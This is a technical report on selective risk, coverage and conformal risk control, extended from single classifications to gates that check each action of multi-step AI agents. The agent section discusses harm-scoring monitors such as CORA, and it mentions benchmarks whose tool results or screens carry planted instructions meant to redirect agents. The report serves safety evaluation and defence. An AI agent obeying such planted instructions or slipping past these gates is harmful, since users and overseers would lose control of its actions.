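# Selective risk and coverage for AI agents that act over many steps

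## Selective prediction for a single decision

Selective prediction is a branch of machine learning that studies systems that can decline to answer. For instance, a program that classifies chest X-rays can label the scans where its confidence is high and leave the rest to a radiologist. Such a system's coverage is the share of cases it handles by itself, and its selective risk is its average loss on those cases. The idea goes back to C. K. Chow's 1957 work on character recognition, and most of the theory since then treats decisions one at a time, with each case unrelated to the one before.

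An AI agent, by contrast, is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task through dozens or hundreds of linked actions, such as searching a database, editing a file, running a test or sending a payment. Developers would like to report the same two numbers for an agent that they can already report for a classifier, which are the share of cases it handles alone (coverage) and the share of those it gets wrong (selective risk). How well these numbers apply to agents depends on exactly what they measure for a single decision.

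### Coverage, selective risk and the curve between them

The usual notation, which Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, took over from earlier work by El-Yaniv and Wiener, splits the system into two functions. The predictor f turns an input x into an answer f(x). The selection function g turns the same input into 1 (accept the answer) or 0 (abstain). A loss compares the answer with the truth; in the simplest case it is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Writing E for the average over the whole population of cases,

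coverage = E[g]

selective risk = E[loss × g] / E[g]

The division by E[g] restricts the average to accepted cases. If the system always abstains, selective risk has no value at all.

In practice, g is nearly always a threshold on a confidence score. For a neural classifier, the most common score is the largest output of its final layer, whose outputs are positive and sum to one. The score does not have to be a true probability, because only its ranking of the cases matters.

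Suppose a classifier faces ten cases, ranked from most to least confident, and gets the third, eighth and tenth wrong. Lowering the threshold accepts them one after another. (The last two columns hold quantities that come up below.)

| Cases accepted | Newest case | Selective risk | E[loss × g] | E[g × (loss − 0.2)] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0% | 0% | −0.02 |
| 2 | right | 0% | 0% | −0.04 |
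| 3 | wrong | 33% | 10% | +0.04 |
| 4 | right | 25% | 10% | +0.02 |
| 5 | right | 20% | 10% | 0 |
| 6 | right | 17% | 10% | −0.02 |
| 7 | right | 14% | 10% | −0.04 |
| 8 | wrong | 25% | 20% | +0.04 |
| 9 | right | 22% | 20% | +0.02 |
| 10 | wrong | 30% | 30% | +0.10 |

The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. In this example, it starts at zero, jumps to 33% at 30% coverage because of a single confident mistake, falls as correct answers are added, and ends at the classifier's overall error rate of 30%. Curves from large test sets are smoother. *SelectiveNet* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019) trained a predictor and its selection function together on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, and measured 6.79% error at full coverage, 2.43% at 90%, 0.86% at 80% and 0.32% at 70%.

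They also found that actual coverage can differ from the target. A standard confidence threshold that they set on training data for 75% coverage accepted only 64% of the test images. The threshold is easy to reset on a fresh unlabelled sample, because counting acceptances doesn't require labels. It is harder to rank predictions well by how likely they are to be correct. Pugnana, Perini and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*, compared 18 methods on 44 datasets and found that none was clearly best.

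### Choosing the threshold

Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes the optimum rejection rule, which *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) restates in modern terms. Abstaining incurs a fixed loss c. For each input, the rule finds the answer with the lowest expected loss and abstains if that loss exceeds c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through the two-class case with c = 0.2, where the rule answers "positive" if the probability of positive exceeds 0.8, answers "negative" if it is below 0.2, and abstains in between.

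The penalty for abstaining can be hard to set. Geifman and El-Yaniv give the example of an autopilot that disengages itself. One alternative is to cap selective risk and maximise coverage, and another is to set a minimum coverage and minimise selective risk. Franc and colleagues proved that all three formulations have the same kind of optimal strategy, which is to pick the best available answer and accept it when its conditional risk is below a threshold. The threshold depends on the formulation, and cases exactly at it may need to be decided at random.

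It follows from their result that, with a ceiling on selective risk, the threshold is never below the ceiling and is often above it. Suppose half the cases in a population have no risk of error and the other half have a 4% risk. A 2% ceiling allows the system to accept every case, because the average risk is 2%. A selective risk of 2% therefore does not guarantee that each accepted case has a risk of 2% or less.

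These rules presuppose known probabilities. The 2017 method of Geifman and El-Yaniv does without them. It takes a trained classifier, any confidence score, a set of m labelled cases, a target r* and a small failure probability δ. It sorts the cases by confidence and runs a binary search over thresholds. At each threshold it counts the errors among accepted cases and computes, from the exact binomial distribution, an upper bound on the true error rate. A bound under the target means that the search can try accepting more; otherwise it accepts less. Because the search looks at about log₂ m thresholds, each bound gets only that fraction of δ. When the final bound meets the target, the guarantee reads

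Pr{selective risk > r*} < δ,

where the probability refers to the luck of the draw of the labelled sample, and the cases must be independent draws from the population on which the system will run.

With δ = 0.001 and a 1% target on CIFAR-10, the resulting classifier accepted 78.6% of the test images and misclassified 0.92% of those. Without abstention, the same network misclassified about 6.5% of the test images. On CIFAR-100, with a hundred classes and a much weaker network, a 2% target left only 21% coverage. The guarantee holds for any score, but a poor score lowers coverage or keeps the bound from reaching the target at all.

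### Accepted loss

Selective risk multiplied by coverage is E[loss × g], the average loss over all cases with abstentions counted as zero. This report calls it accepted loss. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) calls it generalized risk. For right-or-wrong answers, it is the probability that a case is both accepted and wrong. An accepted loss of 1% means a selective risk of 2% at 50% coverage and 20% at 5% coverage.

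Selective risk is the relevant quantity for a patient whose scan the system has just accepted. A hospital that counts undetected errors per thousand scans received needs the accepted loss. Traub and colleagues prefer accepted loss for comparing methods across all thresholds, because averaging selective risk over the curve gives too much weight to a few highly confident failures, like the third case in the table.

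Confusing selective risk with accepted loss can reverse a verdict. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, imagine one language model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% right. Their accepted losses, the rates of wrong answers over all questions, are 0.05% and 8%. That gap comes mostly from how few questions the first model answers, and the second might also reach 99% if it answered only its most confident 5%. They also point out that withholding answers at random lowers accepted loss without improving any decision. Withholding half the answers this way halves coverage and accepted loss but leaves selective risk unchanged.

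Accepted loss is technically convenient because it never falls as coverage grows. Lowering the threshold can only add cases, and each added case adds a loss of zero or more. In the table, accepted loss (fourth column) rises steadily from 0% to 30%, while selective risk moves both up and down.

A small rearrangement removes the awkward division. Selective risk is at most r when E[loss × g] ≤ r × E[g], which is the same as

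E[g × (loss − r)] ≤ 0,

provided the system accepts anything at all. Yu and Liu (2026), in *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, build their bounds on this expression, and Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, use it to define a safe threshold for a stream of decisions. It works like an account. An abstention changes nothing, an accepted correct answer pays in r, and an accepted error takes out 1 − r. At r = 0.2, one error uses up the credit from four correct answers.

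The balance can rise or fall as the threshold drops. In the last column, it is negative when one or two cases are accepted, positive at three or four, zero or negative from five to seven, and positive after that. A threshold that accepts seven cases can therefore be safe even when a stricter one that accepts three is not.

### Conformal prediction and the other "coverage"

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed from the late 1990s, adds guarantees to any predictor without assuming a particular distribution for the data. It usually produces a set of candidate answers instead of abstaining. A developer takes labelled cases and scores how badly the true answer to each one fits the model's prediction. With 99 cases and a target error rate of 10%, the cutoff is the 90th smallest score. For a new input, the set contains every candidate whose score is at or below the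 cutoff, and it includes the true answer with a probability of at least 90%.

The conformal literature also calls this probability "coverage", but it is a different quantity from E[g], the share of cases that a system handles alone. A system that lists every possible answer to every question never abstains and always includes the truth, but it is useless. "Set coverage" is a clearer name for the conformal quantity and leaves "coverage" free for E[g]. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) combines the two by first deciding which inputs to accept and then calibrating answer sets for the accepted ones.

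Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the method from "is the truth in the set?" to other losses. Let λ be a dial on which larger values mean more caution, and let Lᵢ(λ) be the loss on calibration case i at setting λ, between 0 and 1. The method picks the smallest λ for which

(1 + L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ)) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

and the expected loss on the next case is then at most α.

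The extra 1 stands for the loss on the next case, which is still unknown but cannot exceed 1. The corrected average is therefore a worst case for the average loss over all n + 1 cases. The argument requires the cases to be exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution stays the same under any reordering, so the new case is equally likely to be any of the n + 1. This holds for independent draws from one population but not for a series that drifts over time. The loss must also be monotone, meaning that a more cautious setting never makes any case worse. Otherwise, the worst-case calculation could select a setting that is more cautious than necessary and still does more harm.

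For a gate that accepts or abstains, λ is the confidence threshold and the natural loss is loss × g. This loss never increases as λ rises, and it is zero when the system abstains on everything, so standard conformal risk control bounds accepted loss. With the ten cases above and α = 20%, accepting seven is within the limit, at (1 + 1)/11 or 18%, but accepting eight exceeds it, at (1 + 2)/11 or 27%. For an α of 1%, the method needs at least 99 calibration cases before it can accept anything, because with fewer cases the added 1 alone puts the result above 1%.

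Its guarantee is also of a weaker kind than the 2017 one. As *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) makes explicit, the expected loss is an average over both the calibration data and the new case, so an unlucky calibration set can yield a threshold with a true loss above α. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) gives a construction that improves any valid procedure of this type under the same assumption of exchangeability.

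Replacing loss × g with g × (loss − r) in the formula would target selective risk, but the guarantee can fail because that quantity is not monotone. Angelopoulos and colleagues constructed non-monotone losses for which the method's expected loss comes arbitrarily close to the maximum. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) showed that the excess over the target depends on stability, meaning how far the chosen threshold moves when one calibration case is removed. The threshold moves little if the running error rate crosses the target once and cleanly, and a lot if the rate hovers near the target. The excess can be small in ordinary use. On ImageNet, a large image benchmark, with 1,000 calibration cases and a 90% accuracy target, the estimated correction was 0.006, and the uncorrected method landed just under the target.

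*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for thresholds on a finite grid, provided the calibration sample is large relative to the grid. Other methods, such as *Learn then Test* (2021), return to guarantees that hold with high probability and count errors only among accepted cases. These guarantees need a larger safety margin when coverage is low. The margin grows in proportion to 1/π in the older type of bound that Yu and Liu take as their baseline, where π is the lowest coverage the user will tolerate, and in proportion to 1/√π in their own bound. When π is 1%, the two factors are 100 and 10.

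### From one decision to a run

A run is all of an agent's work on one task, from the request to the end or to a handoff. At step t, the history hₜ contains the request and everything that has happened so far. The agent proposes an action aₜ, such as a call to a software tool. If the action goes ahead, the environment returns an observation oₜ, and both join the history for the next step. The run ends after T steps, where T varies between runs. The selection function becomes a gate g(hₜ, aₜ), which equals 1 if the agent may execute the action and 0 if it must abstain.

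A developer can treat each proposed action as a case. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) define selective risk and coverage for tool calls this way in *CASEL*, a proposal for a control layer between an agent and its tools. Three features of runs complicate the separate question of what these terms should mean for a whole run.

Steps in a run depend on each other. A file name misread at step 3 can spoil every later step up to step 20, so twenty steps from one run carry less information than twenty independent cases. Zhang and colleagues account for this by keeping only one random step from each calibration run. In their simulation, the lowest selective risk they could certify with 40,000 such records was 1.4% per step, although the certified policy's true risk was 0.35%.

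When an agent abstains, it also changes its later steps. In the table, declining case 8 has no effect on case 9. But if a gate blocks an agent's database search, the agent never sees the results, and it proposes something else, asks the user, or stops. The evaluation must therefore include this fallback. This can be true even for single decisions. *Conformal Arbitrage* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) replaces plain rejection with a handover to a more cautious model or a human, whose errors then count too. The effect is larger for an agent, because logs from ungated runs record histories that the gated agent may never reach.

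Finally, harm may be irreversible. Zhang and colleagues compare a read-only search with a money transfer, each with a 20% chance of being wrong. The search is easy to repeat, but the transfer can't be undone. They weight each failure by its consequence and let the available safeguards depend on whether the action is reversible. The agent can rehearse a reversible edit in a sandbox. For an irreversible action, it can't use the sandbox but can ask a person for approval. Weighting makes a bad transfer count for more in the average, but enough successful searches will still offset one lost payment.

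## Ways to define risk and coverage over a run

One way to measure an agent's risk and coverage is to treat each proposed tool call as a case. Someone who delegates a whole task may also want to know how often a run contains any harm, how often a finished run contains any, or how much of the work the agent does before it hands over. Researchers call all of these measures "risk" or "coverage", and the risk figures for the same set of runs can differ by a factor of 18.

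Suppose an agent works on 100 tasks, each of which needs 20 steps. A gate checks every proposed step, and at the first refusal the run ends and a person takes over. Eighty runs finish, and four of them include one harmful action each. The gate stops the other 20 runs when the agent proposes its eleventh step. In two of those, the agent has already executed one harmful action. Altogether, the agent proposes 1,820 steps and executes 1,800, six of which are harmful.

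For run i, let pᵢ be the number of steps the agent proposed, nᵢ the number it executed, and kᵢ the number of executed steps that were harmful. Let Hᵢ be 1 if the run contains any harmful executed step, and let Aᵢ be 1 if the run finishes without a stop. Each Σ sums over all N runs.

| Quantity | Formula | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Selective step risk | Σkᵢ / Σnᵢ | 6/1,800 = 0.33% |
| Accepted step loss | Σkᵢ / Σpᵢ | 6/1,820 = 0.33% |
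| Step risk averaged by run | (1/N) Σ(kᵢ/nᵢ) | 0.40% |
| Accepted-run loss | (1/N) ΣAᵢHᵢ | 4/100 = 4% |
| Selective run risk | ΣAᵢHᵢ / ΣAᵢ | 4/80 = 5% |
| Stopped-prefix loss | (1/N) ΣHᵢ | 6/100 = 6% |
| Step coverage of proposals | Σnᵢ / Σpᵢ | 1,800/1,820 = 98.9% |
| Step coverage of planned steps | Σnᵢ / planned steps | 1,800/2,000 = 90% |
| Run coverage | ΣAᵢ / N | 80/100 = 80% |

### Units and denominators

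The step figures give the chance that a randomly chosen action is harmful, as an auditor sampling logged actions would find, while the run figures give the chance that a randomly chosen task goes wrong. Neither determines the other. In the example, the six harmful actions fall in six different runs. If they had all happened in one run, selective step risk would still be 0.33%, but stopped-prefix loss would drop to 1%.

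A risk and a coverage should be paired only if they are based on the same cases. Multiplying the selective run risk of 5% by the run coverage of 80% gives the accepted-run loss of 4%. Likewise, selective step risk times step coverage of proposals gives accepted step loss. But multiplying the step risk of 0.33% by the run coverage of 80% gives a meaningless number, and readers may do this if a report prints the two side by side.

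The two versions of step coverage differ because a stopped run adds only one refused proposal to the count, however much work remains. The gate in the example accepts 98.9% of proposals even though it leaves half the work undone in a fifth of the runs. Dividing by planned steps instead of proposals includes the missing work, but real agents rarely have a fixed plan, so a developer would have to estimate the missing steps from ungated runs or a reference solution.

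A run can count toward run coverage even if the agent fails its task. In *G-CARB*, Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026) report separately how often the gate intervenes and how often the agent completes its task before any handoff. They replayed 984 logged runs of an agent built on the language model Qwen2.5-14B. The tasks came from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which tool results may contain planted instructions meant to redirect the agent. At the most permissive setting, the gate stopped nothing, so run coverage was 100%. The agent completed 43.6% of the tasks, and 13.3% of the runs contained a harmful event. A run can fall into both groups, so these figures don't show what share of runs were both successful and free of harm. In the 100-run example, that share is at most 76%.

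### Pooling steps or averaging within runs

There are two ways to turn the steps of many runs into one rate. The first pools the steps from all runs and divides the number of harmful steps by the number of executed steps. *Bounded-Abstention Multi-horizon Time-series Forecasting* (2026) defines selective risk this way for a forecaster that may decline to predict some or all future time steps. Its selective risk is the expected total loss on accepted steps divided by the expected number of accepted steps.

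The alternative is to compute a rate within each run and average over runs. Yu and colleagues use such a rate as a baseline. In the example, the rate is 1/20 in four runs, 1/10 in two and zero in the rest, which averages to 0.40%. Averaging over runs gives every task equal weight, whereas pooling all steps gives longer runs more weight. The two results differ here because the stopped runs are shorter and have a higher rate of harm per step (1%) than the finished ones (0.25%).

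When runs differ more in length, pooling all steps and averaging by run can give very different rates. For example, if one run has 1,000 harmless steps and nine other runs each have ten steps, including one harmful step, the pooled rate is 9/1,090, or 0.8%, and the rate averaged by run is 9%.

Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) faced the same choice in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* when they measured calibration error, the gap between an agent's stated chance of success and its actual success rate. They asked an agent to estimate its chance of success at each of 954 steps in 300 question-answering runs. The error was 0.125 when every step had equal weight and 0.147 when every run had equal weight. They report both because the first describes the average step and the second describes the average run.

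Averaging within runs lets later harmless steps lower a run's risk score. A run that stops right after a harmful tenth action scores 10%, but the score falls to 5% if the agent then takes ten harmless steps. A looser gate can therefore appear safer without preventing any harm. In the AgentDojo replays, the averaged step rate was 2.7%, even though 13.3% of runs contained harm.

### What follows an abstention

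Accepted-run loss and stopped-prefix loss differ by the two runs that the gate stopped too late. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, use accepted-run loss for agents that retrieve documents and call tools before giving an answer. They combine the risk scores of all steps into one score for the run and accept the run if this score is at or below a threshold λ. The loss is

R(λ) = Y × A(λ),

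where Y is the run's failure label and A(λ) is 1 if the system accepts the run. A run that the system declines counts as zero.

A rejected run should count as zero loss if its final answer is its only consequence, because a withheld answer can't mislead anyone. But if the agent emailed a confidential file at step 6, rejecting the run at step 20 doesn't undo the disclosure, so the loss should be greater than zero.

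Yu and colleagues define stopped-prefix loss to count harm done before a run is stopped. Their gate executes proposals until the first one whose score exceeds λ, then hands control to a person or a sandbox. The steps executed up to that point form the prefix P(λ), and the loss is ℓ(P(λ)), where ℓ lies between 0 and 1, equals zero for an empty prefix and never falls as the prefix grows. In their main version, ℓ becomes 1 as soon as any event on a declared list occurs, and stays at 1 even if the gate later stops the run. The list covers leaks of private data, financial actions, irreversible actions, social actions such as messages, and security events. For an agent with real tools, this is the more accurate of the two run-level losses. The gap between them, two percentage points in the example, measures the harm that came before the stop.

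All the values in the table also assume that the first refusal ends the run. Suppose a person performs the blocked eleventh step in each of the 20 runs and the agent does the remaining nine. The agent would then execute 1,980 of 2,000 proposed steps, raising step coverage to 99% on either denominator. Run coverage would stay at 80% if any human help disqualifies a run, or rise to 100% if only a full handover does. The extra 180 steps could also cause harm. If one of them did, in a run with no earlier harm, the share of runs with harm would rise from 6% to 7%. A coverage figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer states what the system does after it abstains.

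### Two ways to label a step

These calculations require someone to mark which steps failed. An unauthorised payment is easy to mark, but a step that only contributes to failing the task is harder. Lin and colleagues compare two definitions of a successful step. The first requires the step to meet its local goal, such as opening the right file or getting a result from a search. The second requires that the whole task can still be completed afterwards.

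The table applies both to two short runs. In the first, an agent has to book a flight and a hotel within a budget, and it spends nearly all the money on a non-refundable flight. In the second, a search fails and the agent repeats it.

| Step | Met its local goal? | Success still possible? |
|---|---|---|
| Run 1: books the expensive flight | yes | no |
| Run 1: looks for a hotel, finds none it can afford | no | no |
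| Run 2: search times out | no | yes |
| Run 2: repeats the search and gets the result | yes | yes |

The right-hand labels compose, meaning that a run succeeds exactly when every step is labeled "yes". This holds by construction, because a task that has become impossible stays impossible. They also place the first failure at the flight booking, where the damage occurred, while the local labels place it at the hotel search.

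Local labels compose only if no failed step can ever be repaired, which Lin and colleagues call the absorbing-failure convention. Run 2 violates it, as does any agent that retries a tool call or revises its plan. (Even when the convention holds, multiplying the success rates of individual steps can give the wrong success rate for the run, because the steps may depend on each other.)

The advantage of local labels is that an evaluator can usually read them off the screen or the tool's response, but some errors leave no trace at the time. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) gives the example of an agent that enables roaming on the wrong phone line and receives a success message. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) examined 619 failed runs by agents that operate desktop software. In 602 of them, the error became evident within the recorded run, at a median of 17 steps after its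 root cause. In 361, the evidence first appeared at the final step. An evaluator who labels each step as it happens would miss many such errors.

It is harder to establish whether success is still possible, because that depends on continuations nobody has tried. One approach is to restart the agent many times from the same point and count how often it succeeds, but this only estimates that particular agent's chance of success from there. If it fails 20 times out of 20, the task may be impossible from that point or the agent may be weak. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of coding agents, therefore calls an error unrecoverable only in the sense that the agent did not recover from it in the observed run.

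Dokme and colleagues tried to determine whether 129 errors that agents had made in simulated software environments could be repaired. They could restore the exact state after each error and inspect the environment's code. For 57 errors they found a fix and executed it, for 15 they proved that no available operation could repair the damage, and for the other 57 they could establish neither. If nearly half the cases remain undecided even with this access, a gate applied before each step can only use an estimate of whether an error could be repaired. Fixing an error also doesn't prove that the agent can still complete the whole task.

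### Errors that the agent corrects

Agents recover from errors often enough to affect every definition above. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) annotated 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs of agents that browse websites and use office software in *When to Intervene?*. The agents resolved 725 of them (52%) without outside help, often within a few steps. An evaluator who counts a run as failed whenever any step fails would give no credit for these recoveries.

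Opoku and Banahene do count runs this way. If Yⱼ is the failure label of step j, their label for a run of T steps is

Y = 1 − (1 − Y₁)(1 − Y₂)…(1 − Y_T),

which equals 1 as soon as any single step label is 1. They have a reason for it, since an answer can look acceptable even though the agent retrieved the wrong document or trusted a faulty tool. Judging only the final answer would miss those failures. The label suits someone who needs every step to be sound, and is too harsh for someone who only needs the result.

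A developer could instead look only at whether the task succeeded, but an agent can recover from an error and still fail the task, or complete the task with an error still in place. Duan and colleagues count an error as resolved once the agent has removed that problem, whether or not it goes on to complete the task.

The surviving errors can be serious. Dokme and colleagues restarted 12 language models from states just after an error and let them continue. In AppWorld, a simulated set of personal apps, 84 continuations passed the benchmark's test of task success, but 40 of them left the original error in place, and some of those 40 contained a duplicate payment. Dokme and colleagues count a recovery as complete only if the agent fixes the error, leaves protected data intact and finishes the task. In settings with a live simulated user, the agent must also tell the user what went wrong. Without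 help, the best model did this in 16% of attempts. That is far below the 52% reported by Duan and colleagues, partly because they include slips such as typing into the wrong field, while Dokme and colleagues selected errors that had changed stored data and still needed repair.

For harm, the developer must decide whether a repair cancels the loss. Yu and colleagues count an event even if the agent later reverses it, and they note that crediting repairs would require a different loss. Crediting repairs can also break the monotone condition that conformal risk control relies on, because more caution can then increase the loss. Suppose an agent pays an invoice twice at step 8 and reverses the second payment at step 12. With credit for repairs, the run has a loss of 0 if it finishes, but a loss of 1 if a stricter gate stops it at step 10.

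If the agent had reversed the damage in two of the six harmful runs in the example, 6% of runs would have contained a harmful event and 4% would have ended with harm still in place. Both figures are informative, so a developer can calibrate the gate on the first and report the second alongside it.

### CORA, a gate for single actions

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies the step-level definitions to agents that operate a phone by tapping, typing and swiping. A trained model, the Guardian, takes the user's goal, recent history, current screen and proposed action as input and assigns the action a risk score s between 0 and 1. If s is at or below a threshold τ, the phone executes the action. Otherwise a second model, the Diagnostician, decides whether to abort, ask the user to confirm or have the agent reconsider.

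Let ℓ be 1 if executing the action would be harmful and 0 if not. The loss for one proposed action is

L(τ) = ℓ if s ≤ τ, and 0 otherwise.

CORA chooses τ by conformal risk control, treating each proposed action as a case. It uses a set of labelled actions to find the largest, and so least cautious, τ whose average loss stays within a harm budget α after the usual correction for the next case. If the actions are exchangeable, the expected accepted step loss is at most α.

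Feng and colleagues write that setting α to 0.01 ensures that on average "no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful". Autonomous actions are the ones that the gate accepts, so this describes selective step risk, whereas the calibration bounds accepted step loss. The two are close when the gate rarely refuses, but selective step risk can be much higher when it refuses often, as it might with a weak agent or a risky set of tasks. If the gate accepts only 100 of 1,000 proposals and ten of those 100 are harmful, accepted step loss is 10/1,000, or 1%, which is within the budget, but selective step risk is 10/100, or 10%.

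In CORA's own tests, accepted step loss and selective step risk were close because coverage was high. On 1,075 held-out steps with a 5% budget, the rule gave τ = 0.952. The gate accepted 89.95% of the actions, and accepted step loss was 2.42%, which corresponds to a selective step risk of about 2.7%.

Human annotators and an automated judge label a proposed action after seeing the user's goal, the screen and the action, but not what happens afterwards. They mark the action as harmful if it would violate the goal or materially advance an unsafe outcome. For tasks in which the agent itself makes the mistake, the judge is instructed to treat opening pages and typing search terms as usually harmless, and to allow the action when the evidence is insufficient. These labels are reproducible and use the same kind of information that the gate has, but they cannot capture harm that becomes apparent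 only later or that several acceptable-looking steps cause together.

Feng and colleagues also built a benchmark, Phone-Harm, around labels of this kind. It contains 150 harmful tasks in 29 apps and 150 harmless ones. The harmful tasks are split equally among requests for something harmful, instructions planted on the screen, and mistakes by the agent on a legitimate request. Each violation is designed to happen at an identifiable step, such as a tap on "Send" or "Confirm".

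Feng and colleagues call accepted step loss the "harm rate" and selective step risk the "macro harm rate". They call step coverage, the share of steps that the system executes, the "goal achievement rate", though it does not measure whether the agent achieved any goal.

| System and tasks | Accepted step loss | Step coverage | Selective step risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA, 150 harmful tasks | 4.37% | 79.80% | 5.34% |
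| CORA, all 300 tasks | 2.19% | 89.69% | 2.44% |
| AutoGLM without CORA, all 300 tasks | 1.79% | 72.22% | 2.48% |

AutoGLM, an existing phone agent, looks safer on its own than CORA by accepted step loss, but it also executes fewer steps, and the two have practically equal selective step risk. The three columns are consistent with their definitions over all 300 tasks, but less so over the harmful tasks alone. There, CORA's figures imply a selective step risk of 5.5% rather than 5.34%, and an agent based on GPT-5 mini has a reported selective risk (0.34%) below its accepted loss (0.40%), which is arithmetically impossible. Small differences between systems on that half of the benchmark therefore mean little. The conformal guarantee also doesn't formally extend to Phone-Harm, because people wrote its tasks independently of the calibration data.

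CORA interrupted the agent at 19.23% of steps on the harmful tasks and at 0.42% on the harmless ones. All these measures count steps, so they don't show how many tasks involved harm. Feng and colleagues did measure usefulness over whole runs. On 20 ordinary tasks from the AndroidWorld benchmark, AutoGLM completed eight with CORA and six without it.

Feng and colleagues also tested how much the response to an abstention matters, comparing the Diagnostician with a simple set of rules for handling refused actions at the same threshold of 0.952. With the Diagnostician, coverage was 93.30% and accepted step loss was 5.67%. With the rules, the loss was 8.84%. Both losses probably exceeded the 5% budget because the calibration had counted every refused action as zero loss, but both fallbacks allowed some of those actions, many of which were harmful.

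## How small per-step error rates add up

A gate like CORA's can hold harmful actions to 1% of the total, on average. Someone who delegates a task of 50 actions will care more about run risk, the probability that at least one action does harm. If each step is harmful in 1% of runs, run risk can be anywhere from 1% to 50%, depending on whether the harmful steps occur in the same runs or in different ones. The union bound and the chain rule relate these per-step rates to run risk.

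### The union bound and the chain rule

Let Eₜ be the event that step t fails, and let pₜ be its probability over all runs. The union bound is

run risk = Pr(E₁ or E₂ or … or E_T) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + p_T.

The sum on the right is the expected number of failures per run. A run with three failures adds three to the count of failures but only one to the count of failed runs, so the share of failed runs can't exceed the average number of failures per run. This holds regardless of how failures in different steps depend on each other. The two sides are equal when no run fails more than once. This is the case in the earlier example of 100 runs, where multiplying the average of 18 executed steps per run by the step risk of 0.33% gives the stopped-prefix loss of 6%.

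The chain rule uses the hazard hₜ, which is the probability that step t fails given that every earlier step succeeded. A run succeeds if it gets through step 1, then step 2, and so on, so

run success = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − h_T).

This also holds under any dependence between steps, because each hazard already accounts for the earlier steps. If a guarantee keeps every hazard at or below a, run risk is at most 1 − (1 − a)^T. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) derives both results for any chain of calibrated decisions.

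The table shows run risk at a constant hazard, with the union bound in brackets. The bound is capped at 100% because a probability can't be higher than that.

| Failure rate per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% (1%) | 4.9% (5%) | 18.1% (20%) |
| 1% | 9.6% (10%) | 39.5% (50%) | 86.6% (100%) |
| 5% | 40.1% (50%) | 92.3% (100%) | over 99.9% (100%) |

The lower figures require a guarantee on the hazard, which is the probability that step t fails given that every earlier step succeeded. An ordinary conformal guarantee is marginal, meaning it limits how often step t fails over all runs, including runs that have already gone wrong. That is enough for the union bound but not for the chain-rule formula.

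Imagine 100 runs of 50 steps each. At every step exactly one run fails, and it is always a run that had no failure before. Each step has a failure rate of 1%, as a marginal guarantee might require, yet half the runs have failed by the end. The formula would have promised at most 39.5%. It doesn't apply because the hazard climbs from 1/100 at the first step to 1/51, or almost 2%, at the last, as the same single failure falls on fewer and fewer untouched runs. If one unlucky run had instead failed at all 50 steps, the step rates would be the same and run risk would be 1%. (Correlated errors move real agents around within this range.)

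To use the chain-rule formula, a developer could calibrate each step on a fresh set of runs whose earlier steps all succeeded. Li notes that standard conformal prediction doesn't do this automatically, and Li's experiments with a two-step security agent rely on the union bound. The agent classifies network traffic, then identifies the attack variant, producing a set of candidate labels at each step. Li allowed each step to miss the true label 5% of the time, which set the target for the two steps together at 10%. Across six language models and two datasets, at least one of the two sets missed the true label in 7.3% of cases on average. One of the 12 combinations of model and dataset slightly exceeded the target, at 10.6%, which Li attributes to ordinary calibration noise.

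### What a run budget leaves for each step

Suppose a developer wants a run risk of at most 5% over 50 steps. Under the union bound, an equal split allows each step a risk of 5%/50, or 0.1%. The chain rule would allow 1 − 0.95^(1/50), or 0.1025%. When the limit on run risk is this strict, a guarantee on the hazard allows only slightly more risk per step than a marginal guarantee. The difference becomes large only when run risk is already too high for most uses.

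A limit of 0.1% takes a lot of data to calibrate. Under a 1% limit, conformal risk control needs at least 99 cases before it can accept anything. With n cases and a 0.1% limit, the same calculation gives

1/(n + 1) ≤ 0.001, so n ≥ 999.

With exactly 999 cases, the developer has to set the threshold strictly enough that the gate accepts none of the failures in the sample. Allowing the gate to accept one failure requires 1,999 cases, and each additional failure requires another 1,000.

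If every position in a 50-step run gets its own threshold, the developer needs 999 labelled examples per position, or 49,950 in total. A single threshold for all positions needs only 999 labelled steps, one chosen at random from each of 999 ungated sandbox runs. Keeping the expected loss on such a step below 0.1% keeps the average of p₁ to p₅₀ below 0.1%, and therefore their sum below 5%. This works if all runs have 50 steps and the first refusal ends the run, so that the gate can't lead the agent into situations missing from the logs. But it doesn't limit the rate at any particular position. Lin and colleagues found that pooling different points of a run can hide overconfidence that appears only in its later stages.

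These sample sizes give guarantees that hold on average over calibration sets, and Li stresses that combining such guarantees for single steps gives only an average guarantee for the whole run. To establish with 95% confidence that one fixed gate has a failure rate below 0.1%, a developer needs 2,995 independent test cases with no failures, since 0.999^2,995 is just under 0.05. For 95% confidence in 50 separate gates at once, splitting the 5% chance of error equally among them raises the requirement to 6,905 failure-free cases per gate.

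By contrast, conformal risk control applied to whole runs needs only 19 labeled runs for a 5% limit, because 1/(19 + 1) = 0.05. But someone has to label each run from beginning to end, and with only 19, the gate must not accept any failed run in the sample.

### Uneven budgets

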